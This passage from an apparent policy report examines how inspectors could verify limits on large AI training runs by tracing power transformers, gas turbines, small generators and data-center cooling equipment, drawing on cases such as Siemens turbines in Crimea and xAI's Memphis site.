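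But Tarver profits when buyers believe him, and his figure of 12 to 14 months excludes the time before the drawings are approved. Power Magazine notes that utilities have real reasons to be selective, including testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content rules. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, also describes a procurement problem, but blames slow production and steel mills already at capacity.

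Waiting times vary by buyer, which matters to a verifier. A utility that must follow its own purchasing rules may wait three years, but a government building a secret data center could ignore such rules and buy from any factory willing to sell to it.

### Who makes transformers and their steel

Rystad Energy counts more than 260 makers of power transformers, with about 400 plants and capacity of 4,700 GVA in 2025. Hitachi Energy is the largest, and other major suppliers include Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric, Eaton and CG Power. Yao and Dvorkin note that manufacturing data are often proprietary, which makes each firm's market share hard to establish. The market is unevenly divided among these makers, especially for the largest units, but a verifier would still need records from many firms in many countries.

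The United States is the world's largest importer of transformers, according to Power Peak Digest. Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe supplied 70 percent of its imports of units above 100 MVA in 2025. An American register would therefore need good customs records or the cooperation of foreign makers.

The steel for transformer cores comes from fewer companies. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of grain-oriented steel, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Major foreign producers include Nippon Steel in Japan, POSCO in South Korea and Baowu in China. Despite this concentration, steel sales are a poor way to trace transformers to data centers, because a steelmaker knows which transformer maker bought a coil but not where the finished unit will go. The steel can also cross borders before assembly. Wood Mackenzie reports that American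 makers avoid steel tariffs by importing finished cores from Mexico and Canada.

### Following one unit

When a developer orders a 100 MVA transformer for a new data center, the manufacturer's contract records the buyer, the rating, the voltages and usually a delivery address. The buyer also approves the drawings before work starts. Both parties treat the contract and drawings as commercial secrets.

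The buyer named in the contract may not be the final user, because brokers such as Tarver stand between factories and customers. According to Global Data Center Hub, developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that some firms buy production slots at a premium before they have chosen a site. A verifier reading order books would therefore find orders with no location, and sometimes several orders for the same project.

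The best time to register a unit is at its factory test, when an inspector could compare the finished machine, its test report and its nameplate in one visit. The nameplate gives the maker, serial number, rating and voltages. An owner might later swap the plate, but an engineer could still estimate the rating from the unit's size, weight and electrical behavior.

Operators who monitor a transformer's temperature closely can sometimes run it above its nameplate rating, a practice called dynamic transformer rating. Yao and Dvorkin assume that this could reduce the transformer capacity the country needs by 10 percent. A verifier calculating the most computing that a site could support should allow a similar margin above the rating.

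If the transformer crosses a border, the customs declaration usually lists the importer, country of origin, value and size class, but not how the buyer will use it.

Transporting large transformers leaves better clues. In the United States, a large transformer may need one of the country's special railcars for extremely heavy loads, and transport alone can add months to a project, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. Utilities told the GAO that a move can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hauliers also need permits to move oversize loads on public roads, and these permits record the weight and route. Road authorities, railways and haulage firms each hold part of this information. However, a government that is hiding a site also controls the permits.

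Finally, a crew installs the unit in a substation, and the owner adds it to its own asset records. ReliaMag searched for a public national register of US transformers and found none. The Department of Energy did not know how many large power transformers the country had, but estimated that there could be tens of thousands. Registering future deliveries would be much easier than registering units already in place.

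Whether a transformer's records identify a data center then depends on who owns the substation. If the data center owns it, the delivery address identifies the data center. If a utility owns it, the address identifies only a substation that may serve thousands of customers, and the utility can connect a data center to it years later without buying anything. A verifier would need the utility's connection and billing records to trace the transformer further.

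### How many transformers go to data centers?

Data centers use only a small share of the world's transformers. CleanTechnica's *US Hydropower Faces Supply Chain Challenges With Large Power Transformers* (2026) notes that more than 90 percent of the power Americans use passes through a high-voltage transformer, so almost every user of electricity adds to demand for them.

Rystad Energy's figures give a rough upper bound on the share of global transformer manufacturing capacity that data centers could use. Data centers used 539 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 62 gigawatts, which requires about 65 GVA of transformers at a power factor of 0.95. If every data center replaced its main transformers in a single year, the order would use about 1.4 percent of global capacity, or less than 3 percent if doubled to allow for peak loads and spares.

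The Johns Hopkins model gives a similar result for the United States. Its baseline scenario implies that data centers will need about 12 GVA of their own transformers in 2030, under 2 percent of the 754 GVA of equipment in the model. Wood Mackenzie attributes growing demand for power transformers to general load growth, renewable energy, storm damage and the replacement of old units. It links data centers and factories to demand for smaller distribution transformers, switchgear and wire.

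Trapnell reports a much larger estimate from the Johns Hopkins researchers, who say data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the expected equipment shortages. The two findings are compatible because a new data center buys few transformers itself but needs power plants and transmission lines, which require many more. Most of those units go to utilities and generating companies, so tracing them would not lead a verifier to the data center.

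A verifier could sort orders by buyer, set aside units that known utilities, wind farms and solar farms had bought for their own use, and ask the remaining buyers to explain their purchases. Many would be factories, mines or rail operators, but a company that bought a 100 MVA transformer and had no visible industrial plant would warrant a visit.

The very largest transformers are also few enough that inspectors could check each one. Li, in *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*, reports that 27 European transmission operators plan to add 2,820 power transformers by 2035, or roughly 300 a year. Checking every size of transformer that could supply a forbidden training run would be much harder.

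### Smaller and refurbished units

A data center can draw 100 MVA through four 25 MVA transformers sharing the load in parallel, and it loses only a quarter of the supply if one fails. Three such transformers could supply the 60 MW that a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes on H100s, and a register that covered only transformers of 100 MVA or more would miss all three.

Smaller transformers are also easier to get. Power Peak Digest gives lead times of more than 12 months for units above 20 MVA and more than 24 months for those above 100 MVA. At Yao and Dvorkin's average, a 25 MVA unit contains about 26 tons of steel, so it is far easier to move than a larger one.

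The smallest alternative is the distribution transformer, which serves streets and individual buildings. Forty 2.5 MVA units could together carry 100 MVA, and buyers waited only about 30 weeks for distribution transformers in mid-2025, according to ReliaMag. Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* reports 34 manufacturers in the US market and 1.5 million units shipped in 2021, so an order for forty more would not stand out.

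Distribution transformers work at medium voltage and cannot connect directly to a transmission line. A 100 MW site that relied on them would need a nearby substation with that much spare capacity, or several generators of its own. In the first case, the substation would still contain a large transformer, but the utility would own it and might have installed it decades ago.

Monitoring factories would miss used equipment. According to pv magazine, some American developers already refurbish old units to use until new ones arrive. Yao and Dvorkin describe refurbishment and life extension as rare in practice, so they may not add much to national supply, but a secret site would need only a few units. Many old transformers could be candidates for refurbishment. ReliaMag cites federal estimates from about 2011 that 70 percent of large US transformers were at least 25 years old, and a report that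 some were still operating after 70 years.

A refurbished transformer would still leave traces at the repair shop and during transport. A violator could avoid these by taking over a closed smelter or power station with transformers already in place. Equipment orders would not reveal that site, but its electricity use might.

### High-voltage switchgear

Switchgear is scarce for many of the same reasons as transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimates that US demand for high-voltage switchgear grew 95 percent between 2019 and 2025. Lead times for high-voltage circuit breakers reached about 151 weeks by late 2023, according to a Duke University study cited by Cobb County Courier. The average lead time for all switchgear was 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. For standard medium-voltage systems, Rystad Energy's 2026 figures are lead times of 24 to 32 weeks and prices 45 to 50 percent above those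 of 2020.

Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova all make high-voltage switchgear, while ABB, Schneider Electric and Eaton are among the many makers of medium-voltage equipment. As with transformers, the records include an order, a test certificate, a nameplate and a delivery address. But most switchgear is smaller than a large transformer and easier to ship in sections, and utilities, factories and large buildings all buy it. A verifier would therefore have to track more units, with less evidence of where each one went.

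A breaker's rating also gives a much looser limit on computing. In a three-phase system, the standard arrangement for large loads, capacity in MVA equals √3 times the voltage in kilovolts times the current in kiloamperes. A common 2,000-ampere breaker on a 230-kilovolt line can therefore carry almost 800 MVA. A site that needs 100 MVA draws only about 250 amperes at that voltage, but its owner may install the same breaker because it is a standard size. The purchase would suggest a high-voltage connection, but not whether the site needs 100 MVA or several times as much.

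## Can gas turbines and other on-site generators be traced?

A large transformer can often be traced only to a utility with thousands of customers. When a data center generates its own electricity, there is no utility in between, so whoever buys or rents the generators is usually powering one site. A verifier could find that buyer more easily for larger machines, because three companies make most of the world's largest gas turbines, while dozens make generators small enough to deliver by truck.

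### Why data centers buy generators

Developers generate their own power mainly to save time, because a large new grid connection can take years. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) quotes Tobias Hang, who runs investor relations at the German manufacturer Siemens Energy, as saying that customers pay extra for early delivery because speed is "currently more critical than efficiency". He sees this most clearly in data-center projects. Energy Central's *AI Boom Shifts the Mix of GE Vernova's Customers, CEO Says* (2026) reports that data-center companies now buy turbines directly instead of leaving the purchase to a utility. That helps a verifier, because the manufacturer's contract then names a technology company.

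A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin rows of blades on a shaft, which turns a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are the large machines in power stations, and aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines. Piston engines work like truck engines but are larger. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

| Generator | Typical size of one unit | Wait for delivery | Makers |
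|---|---|---|---|
| Large heavy-duty turbine | 100 to more than 500 MW | Three to five years or more | Three dominate |
| Small heavy-duty turbine | 60 to 100 MW | Often shorter | The same three and several others |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | Shorter, but growing | A few, plus firms that rebuild used engines |
| Piston engine | About 1 to 20 MW | Shorter | Many |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW per module, in groups | Often months | Few |

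The sizes for small heavy-duty and aeroderivative turbines are for products of GE Vernova, an American company that was formerly General Electric's energy business. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, gave them at an investor conference in March 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). He said that many data-center developers install smaller generators while they wait for large ones. A heavy-duty turbine ordered now arrives in about three years but cannot start running for about five. Strazik expects the small units to become backup power once the large turbines are running, replacing the diesel generators that data centers traditionally use.

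### Three makers and their order books

Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) describes GE Vernova as one of three global manufacturers of gas turbines. The other two are Siemens Energy, which will rename itself Omterra from January 2027, and Japan's Mitsubishi Power. Ansaldo Energia in Italy and Doosan Enerbility in South Korea also make large models. Doosan announced in October 2025 that it would supply two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company, so a determined buyer can already buy from outside those three.

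The parts inside the turbines also come from a small group of suppliers. In Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*, two specialists from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, identify rotor forgings and hot-section blades as the current chokepoints. A rotor forging is the heavy steel piece that becomes the turbine's shaft, and hot-section blades are the ones the burning gas hits first. Manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades, which crews fitted later at the site. An inspector at the factory gate might therefore see an incomplete machine, but the missing parts would have separate shipping records.

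GE Vernova's order book has more than doubled in a little over a year. The table combines the company's results with figures from Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025), Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) and Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Slot reservations are deposits on future production that are not yet firm orders.

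| Date | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 29 GW | 21 GW | 50 GW | Axios |
| June 2025 | – | – | 55 GW | GE Vernova |
| September 2025 | – | – | 62 GW | GE Vernova |
| December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 83 GW | GE Vernova |
| March 2026 | – | – | 100 GW | GE Vernova |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW | Turbomachinery Magazine |
| September 2026 | – | – | 122 GW | Zonebourse |

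Demand has repeatedly exceeded GE Vernova's forecasts. In autumn 2025 Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December (Utility Dive, 2025), but it reached 83 GW. Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was predicting at least 130 GW by the end of the year. The company planned to raise annual output to 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. At 20 GW a year, the September total would take six years to build.

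Siemens Energy had 69 GW of firm orders at the end of June 2026, after booking 15 GW and shipping 6 GW in three months, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Including reservations, it expected 90 to 100 GW of commitments by the end of September. Hang said in June that the company was booked out until its 2028 financial year and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. But in April, Jessica Jensen, one of its American sales executives, had said that production was sold out and that new orders were for 2030 and 2031, according to Womack (2026), in *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*.

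Mitsubishi Power has the longest waits. Javier Cavada, who runs its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, says that lead times have grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more, and that the company is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. He puts world demand for gas turbines at over 100 GW a year, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026).

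Inspectors could manage a few hundred large machines a year. GE Vernova took orders for 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026, or about 200 a year at that rate. If the three makers cooperated, they could give a verifier a fairly complete list, whereas a similar list of transformers would need hundreds of makers to take part. The three turbine makers are based in the United States, Germany and Japan, which are close allies, so the list would also depend on those governments, and a rival state might not trust it.

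### How many turbines go to data centers?

Data centers account for about 22 to 25 percent of GE Vernova's 83 GW of commitments. Strazik said in March 2026 that they made up 10 to 15 percent of firm orders and about a third of slot reservations. At the December totals, that is 4 to 6 GW of firm orders and about 14 GW of reservations. He expected data centers to make up about a third of 2026 orders. Energy Central reports a similar estimate from him, that large technology companies could make up 25 percent of customers in 2026, up from 10 percent a year earlier.

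These shares count only direct purchases, so they leave out turbines that utilities buy to serve data centers.

Data centers' share of Siemens Energy's turbine orders is less clear. Jensen said data-center developers placed the bulk of its new orders, but she sells to American customers, and the rest of the world buys turbines for other reasons. Hang called data centers an "important contributor" within a diversified order book. He forecasts a world market of 110 to 120 GW a year, with a base of 70 to 80 GW driven by trends such as the switch from coal to gas. Data centers and AI would account for much of the remaining 40 GW or so. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, also played down the company's dependence on data centers in November 2026, according to cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (2026). He was trying to calm investors who feared stricter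 AI regulation, so he had a reason to stress the other customers.

The EPRI specialists go further and say that data centers usually compete only for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, not for the largest ones. Turbine makers' figures from 2026 suggest that this is out of date or too strong. Even so, most large turbines go to buyers with no AI business, and a verifier would have to rule those out.

### What a slot reservation reveals

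A buyer who wants a turbine in 2031 can reserve a place on the production line now by paying a deposit, which at GE Vernova is usually 20 to 25 percent of the price. The reservation becomes a firm order once the buyer has arranged a gas supply and hired a contractor to design and build the plant. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, says it takes 6 to 18 months to go from reservation to firm order. At Siemens Energy the average is 6 to 12 months.

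Reservations show which companies expect to need a great deal of power, and roughly when, years before construction starts. GE Vernova's data-center reservations totaled about 14 GW at the end of 2025. At the 1.6 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, that is enough for almost 9 million H100s, more than half of the AI computing capacity that customers had received by late 2025. Newer chips would do more computing with the same power, so the buyers' planned computing capacity is larger than this comparison suggests.

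As with transformer orders, however, a reservation often doesn't specify a site. Strazik said that data-center customers have often paid their deposits before choosing one. Utility orders are more likely to name the site. For example, when Siemens Energy confirmed in June 2026 that it would supply 2.6 GW of turbines to Oman, it named the two power stations.

A verifier can best ask where a turbine is going when the buyer converts a reservation to a firm order, because the buyer must by then have a site and a contractor. GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations in the second quarter of 2026. But an order book is little help against a buyer who lies. A company can reserve turbines for an ordinary power station and later divert them, or a firm with no obvious link to AI can buy them for someone else.

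### Service contracts and remote monitoring

A turbine's owner stays in contact with its maker for decades because the machine needs regular maintenance. The first rows of blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and they wear out despite internal cooling and protective coatings. GE's public maintenance guide bases the schedule on running hours and the number of starts. For many models, it suggests inspecting the hot parts after about 24,000 hours, or two years and nine months of continuous running, and overhauling the whole machine after about 48,000 hours.

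Services make up about two-thirds of GE Vernova's power division, and the company has $85 billion of service work under contract. Long-term service agreements commonly base part of the price on how many hours the turbine runs, so the maker needs an accurate count. The maker also knows where to send parts and engineers. For some overhauls, the turbine goes back to the maker's own workshop. In 2022, a Siemens-built turbine from Russia's Nord Stream gas pipeline was in Montreal for maintenance when Canadian sanctions blocked its return, and the Canadian government had to grant an exemption to release it.

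Makers also offer to monitor turbines remotely. Sensors on the machine typically measure its power output, fuel flow, exhaust temperature, vibration, starts and shutdowns, and the owner's contract determines how much of this data the maker receives. Strazik said that when a turbine shuts down unexpectedly or starts to vibrate, the plant's control room staff often phone GE Vernova's remote diagnostic center in Greenville, South Carolina. He expects AI to handle both ends of these calls soon.

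Power output is the most useful of these measurements to a verifier. If a site's operator claimed it was idle while its turbines produced 60 MW for 90 days, the operator would need to explain why, since that is enough electricity for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. If the owner of a declared site agreed to share the data, the maker's record would be a good check on the operator's figures, because the maker has its own commercial reason to count the hours correctly.

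Turbine sensor data would not show what the chips were doing. Large training runs can make power use rise and fall sharply, which might distinguish them from steadier work. But GE Vernova is developing storage equipment that would sit between the generators and the data center and absorb those swings, so the turbine's sensors would record a smoother load.

The owner of a secret site would avoid this monitoring by leaving the data link unplugged, and could hire a third-party firm for repairs instead of the manufacturer. The owner might not need repairs at all, since a 90-day training run lasts 2,160 hours, or 9 percent of the interval before the turbine's hot parts are due for inspection. Service records are therefore much better for tracking a power station that runs for 20 years than a violator who needs power for only three months.

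### Siemens turbines in Crimea

Siemens lost control of four large turbines in Russia even though it knew the buyer, had a contract naming the site and had received several warnings.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union banned companies from supplying energy equipment for use there. Russia needed large turbines for two new power stations it planned on the peninsula. In 2015 a joint venture that Siemens controlled in St Petersburg agreed to sell four turbines to Technopromexport, a state-controlled Russian engineering company. The contract gave their destination as a power station at Taman, in Russia, across the strait from Crimea. Siemens said that it delivered them in the summer of 2016, and that the contract required the buyer to comply with export controls.

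Reuters had reported in 2015, citing unnamed sources, that Russia intended the turbines for Crimea. Siemens relied on its customer's written assurances that they would not go there. In early July 2017 Reuters reported that turbines had arrived on the peninsula. Siemens then announced that, according to reliable sources, someone had modified at least two of the four and moved them to Crimea against its will. Later that month it said the same of all four. Technopromexport claimed to have bought turbines on the second-hand market and modernized them in Russia.

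Siemens sued for the turbines' return and offered to buy them back, but Russian courts rejected its claims. Siemens also stopped delivering power equipment to state-controlled customers in Russia for a time, gave up its stake in a Russian company that supplied control systems, and promised tighter checks on future sales. In August 2017 the EU sanctioned three Russian officials and managers and three companies over the transfer. Siemens said it had not helped install or run the turbines. Both power stations began operating in 2018 and reached full capacity the next year.

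The sales records were accurate except for the destination. Nobody outside Russia appears to have checked that the turbines were still at Taman, and Siemens admitted they had been moved only about a year after delivery. A verifier who inspected each turbine at its declared site on delivery, and again a few months later, would have had a good chance of noticing the move. But the inspections would have needed permission from the Russian government, which wanted the turbines in Crimea.

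The case also shows the risk of relying on service contracts for enforcement. Refusing to supply parts and engineers may make a turbine less efficient and shorten its life, but the four turbines in this case were generating electricity without their maker's support within about two years of their arrival.

### Turbines at xAI's Memphis site

In Memphis, Tennessee, outsiders with a camera found many more generators running than the operator had sought permission for.

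xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started its Colossus data center there in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted, and brought in portable gas turbines to fill the gap. In January 2025 the company applied to the Shelby County Health Department, which regulates local air pollution, for a permit to operate 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit group of lawyers that opposed the project, arranged a flight over the site. Photographs from March showed 35 turbines, which SELC calculated could produce about 420 MW together.

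The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the turbines were running and that xAI was storing the rest. SELC then had the site photographed with a thermal camera. A running turbine releases exhaust at several hundred degrees Celsius, so it stands out clearly from an idle one in thermal images. The images, which SELC published in April, showed at least 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat.

xAI and the Health Department had treated the machines as temporary equipment that could operate for up to 364 days without a permit. In July 2025 the department approved 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. By then a new substation had come into use, and local business leaders had said that xAI was removing some of the other turbines.

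SELC was a party to the dispute, but anyone could examine the photographs, and counting turbines takes little interpretation. At 1.6 kilowatts per H100, 247 MW is enough for about 150,000 chips and 420 MW for about 260,000, so a verifier who relied on the permit application would have missed enough power for more than 100,000 H100s. These chip counts are upper limits, as with transformers, because operators keep spares.

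A thermal image shows only that a turbine is hot at one moment, and a machine at half power looks much like one at full power. SELC knew where to look and could fly there because American airspace is open to private flights. A state hiding a data center would close the airspace, so verifiers would depend on satellites, which capture less detail than a low-flying plane. The operator could also put the turbines inside a building, though the hot exhaust would still have to leave through a stack.

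The maker's records may be of limited use for tracing turbines that arrive on trailers. Rental companies own fleets of these machines, so the maker's customer is the rental company, and the same turbine may serve an oil field one year and a data center the next. In Memphis, the air permit and the photographs provided more information than a sales register would have.

### Small generators instead of large turbines

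A violator who wants to avoid the three big turbine makers can buy smaller machines. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs 60 MW, which could come from one or two aeroderivative turbines, four 16 MW industrial turbines or 24 piston engines of 2.5 MW. A register of turbines above 100 MW would miss all of these. Lowering the threshold to 30 MW would catch the aeroderivative turbines but not the industrial turbines or piston engines. The newest chips might need as little as 5 MW for the same run, so two or three piston engines could be enough.

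The market for small generators is large and growing. The EPRI specialists report record orders in 2025 for turbines under 20 MW and rising interest in piston engines. GE Vernova sold slightly more than 60 aeroderivative turbines in all of 2025 and 61 in the second quarter of 2026 alone. New suppliers are also entering the market. ProEnergy, based in Missouri, rebuilds engine cores from retired airliners into 48 MW generators. Boom Supersonic, which set out to build a passenger jet, has sold turbines based on its engine design to a data-center developer. A verifier tracking ProEnergy's generators would need to trace scrapped aircraft as well as new turbines.

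Piston engines are even harder to trace. Caterpillar, Cummins, Wärtsilä, Rolls-Royce and many other companies sell them to hospitals, ships, mines, factories and farms. Large data centers already own many as emergency generators, and 238 are planned for one site in Anthropic's Project Rainier. At a typical 2 to 3 MW each, those 238 could produce about 500 to 700 MW. Owners normally have a legitimate reason to buy these engines, and a plan to run on them for three months would not appear in any purchase record.

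Strazik argues that heavy-duty turbines are the better choice in the long run because their buyers expect to run them constantly for 20 years, and over that time a few points of efficiency save a great deal of fuel. A state that needs only one training run can pay for the extra fuel that less efficient generators burn, so cost is a weak deterrent to using them.

A data center can avoid any one type of generator more easily than it can avoid buying fuel. Making 60 MW for 90 days takes about 130 million kilowatt-hours. Diesel engines would burn more than 30 million liters to do this, or about a dozen tanker trucks a day. Gas generators that turn 35 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity would need roughly 14 million cubic feet of gas a day, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. That much gas requires a substantial pipeline connection, and the pipeline company would have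 records of the connection and of the gas used each month. A data center that uses its own generators instead of the grid therefore still needs a supplier that meters its energy. This also applies to most fuel cells at data centers, because they run on the same gas.

A government that controls its own gas fields could also avoid the outside supplier. Bitcoin miners already place containers of computers beside oil wells and run them on gas that operators would otherwise burn off, and a violator could do the same at a larger scale. Verifiers would then have no pipeline contract to examine, and the generators' heat might be the only sign visible from above. That heat would be easy to mistake for the flares the generators had replaced.

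## What does cooling equipment reveal about a site?

Computers turn almost all the power they use into heat, so even a data center that generates its own electricity needs cooling. A hall full of AI chips would overheat within minutes if the cooling stopped. The equipment that releases the heat from the site usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. A verifier who can identify and count the units can estimate the site's power without records from a manufacturer or a utility.

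### Why the electricity leaves as heat

A processor computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a small electric charge through material whose resistance turns the energy into heat. Almost none of the energy is stored in the results or leaves the building as light in optical fiber, so a site that steadily draws 100 MW must release about 100 MW of heat.

In a liquid-cooled hall, a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers, transfers the chips' heat to the building's water. Liquid cooling mainly replaces indoor fans and air conditioning, and the heat must still be removed from the building's water.

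A chiller cools water by refrigeration. Liquid refrigerant evaporates at low pressure and absorbs heat from the water. A compressor then squeezes the vapor, which makes it hotter than the outside air or the cooling-tower water, so it can release its heat to either one and turn back into liquid. The compressor's electricity also becomes heat, so a chiller that moves six units of heat for each unit of electricity has to release seven.

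A dry cooler uses fans to blow outside air over coils of warm liquid, as in a car radiator. It has no compressor, so it works only when the air is cooler than the liquid. In dry weather, a cooling tower can cool water below the air temperature by evaporation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how an analyst can tell most of this equipment apart from above.

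| Equipment | How it releases heat | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Evaporates some of the water | Rectangular clusters with a few very large fans |
| Air-cooled chiller | Refrigerates, then blows outside air over hot coils | Container-like boxes with many small fans |
| Water-cooled chiller | Refrigerates, then sends heat to a cooling tower | Usually indoors and out of sight |
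| Dry cooler | Blows outside air over warm coils | Rows of fans, easy to confuse with an air-cooled chiller |

Most of a large site's equipment is visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters, where each pixel covers a 50-centimeter square of ground. Seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters.

Cooling towers also need a large water supply. If evaporation carried away all the heat from a 100 MW site, the towers would lose about 3.6 million liters of water a day, and a water company would have a record of that use. A site with dry coolers would use almost no water.

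### Estimating power from cooling units

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates the power of large AI data centers from their cooling equipment. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling in a satellite image, count the units, and count or measure their fans.
2. Estimate the capacity of one unit. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that physical features, such as the number and diameter of the fans, predict capacity well. It uses separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers.
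3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead" to get the IT power, which is the power that reaches the computers. The division is necessary because the equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies.
4. Multiply the IT power by the PUE at peak load to get the power of the whole site. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

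As formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI demonstrates the second step on a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4.396 kilowatts of heat. That implies a capacity of 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW, which is within 1 percent of the estimate from the image.

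Epoch AI says that cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power, so the overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE. With Google's default PUE of 1.2, this capacity implies that the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW and its total power between 210 and 253 MW. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated 237 MW of IT power for the whole Omaha site. That estimate also draws on regulatory filings and on the chips Google is likely to have installed.

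### How large the errors are

The permit confirms the towers' rated capacity but not how much power the building uses. Operators install spare cooling units for the same reason they install spare transformers. Satellite images also can't show how fast the fans are turning, so the method estimates how much power a site could support, not how much it is using.

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model, depending on the operating conditions the owner chooses. But the model's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. However, Epoch AI had tuned the model using the reference data, which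 explains some of this agreement.

According to its own more cautious summary, about 80 percent of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 MW, the true figure would then usually be between about 143 and 280 MW. This is accurate enough to challenge an operator who declares 100 MW at a site with cooling for 300 MW, but not to expose one who declares 100 MW and uses 130 MW.

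Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, but the units were actually air-cooled condensers. A trained analyst caught the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a 50 percent error might have passed unnoticed.

Other sites show why an analyst needs more than one source. Epoch AI compared six estimates for Stargate Abilene, some based on cooling equipment and others on chips or direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published capacity was 300 MW.

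Some large data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without visible fans, and Epoch AI's model does not cover this design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power.

### Where the signal fades

The examples above all draw more than 100 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten also consider smaller sites. At about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents by their count, they expect a data center to still have conspicuous cooling equipment, such as tall rows of cooling towers on the ground or large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

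This equipment stands out more because the building can be small. A 10 MW data center fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. In a US government survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore a reason to look more closely.

Manufacturers' standard designs for data centers of about 1 MW use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same machines. Central chillers serve 3 percent of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the US, or around 180,000 buildings.

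A 100-kilowatt data center is a shipping container with two to six small cooling units inside and ordinary condensers outside. The condensers look like the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of US commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million buildings. Sharper images would not help tell them apart, because the equipment is the same.

The only test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the 10 MW limit is a program that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. It missed four sites, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer describes the smallest in his notes as a small university cluster.

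Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the result does not rule out a modest ability to find them. The classifier's perfect score above 10 MW is similarly uncertain. A perfect score on 20 sites, for example, would be statistically compatible with missing one large site in seven.

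The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could lie anywhere in that range. It is unclear how easily the classifier could find a 5 MW site. A site of that size could matter a great deal if it used newer chips.

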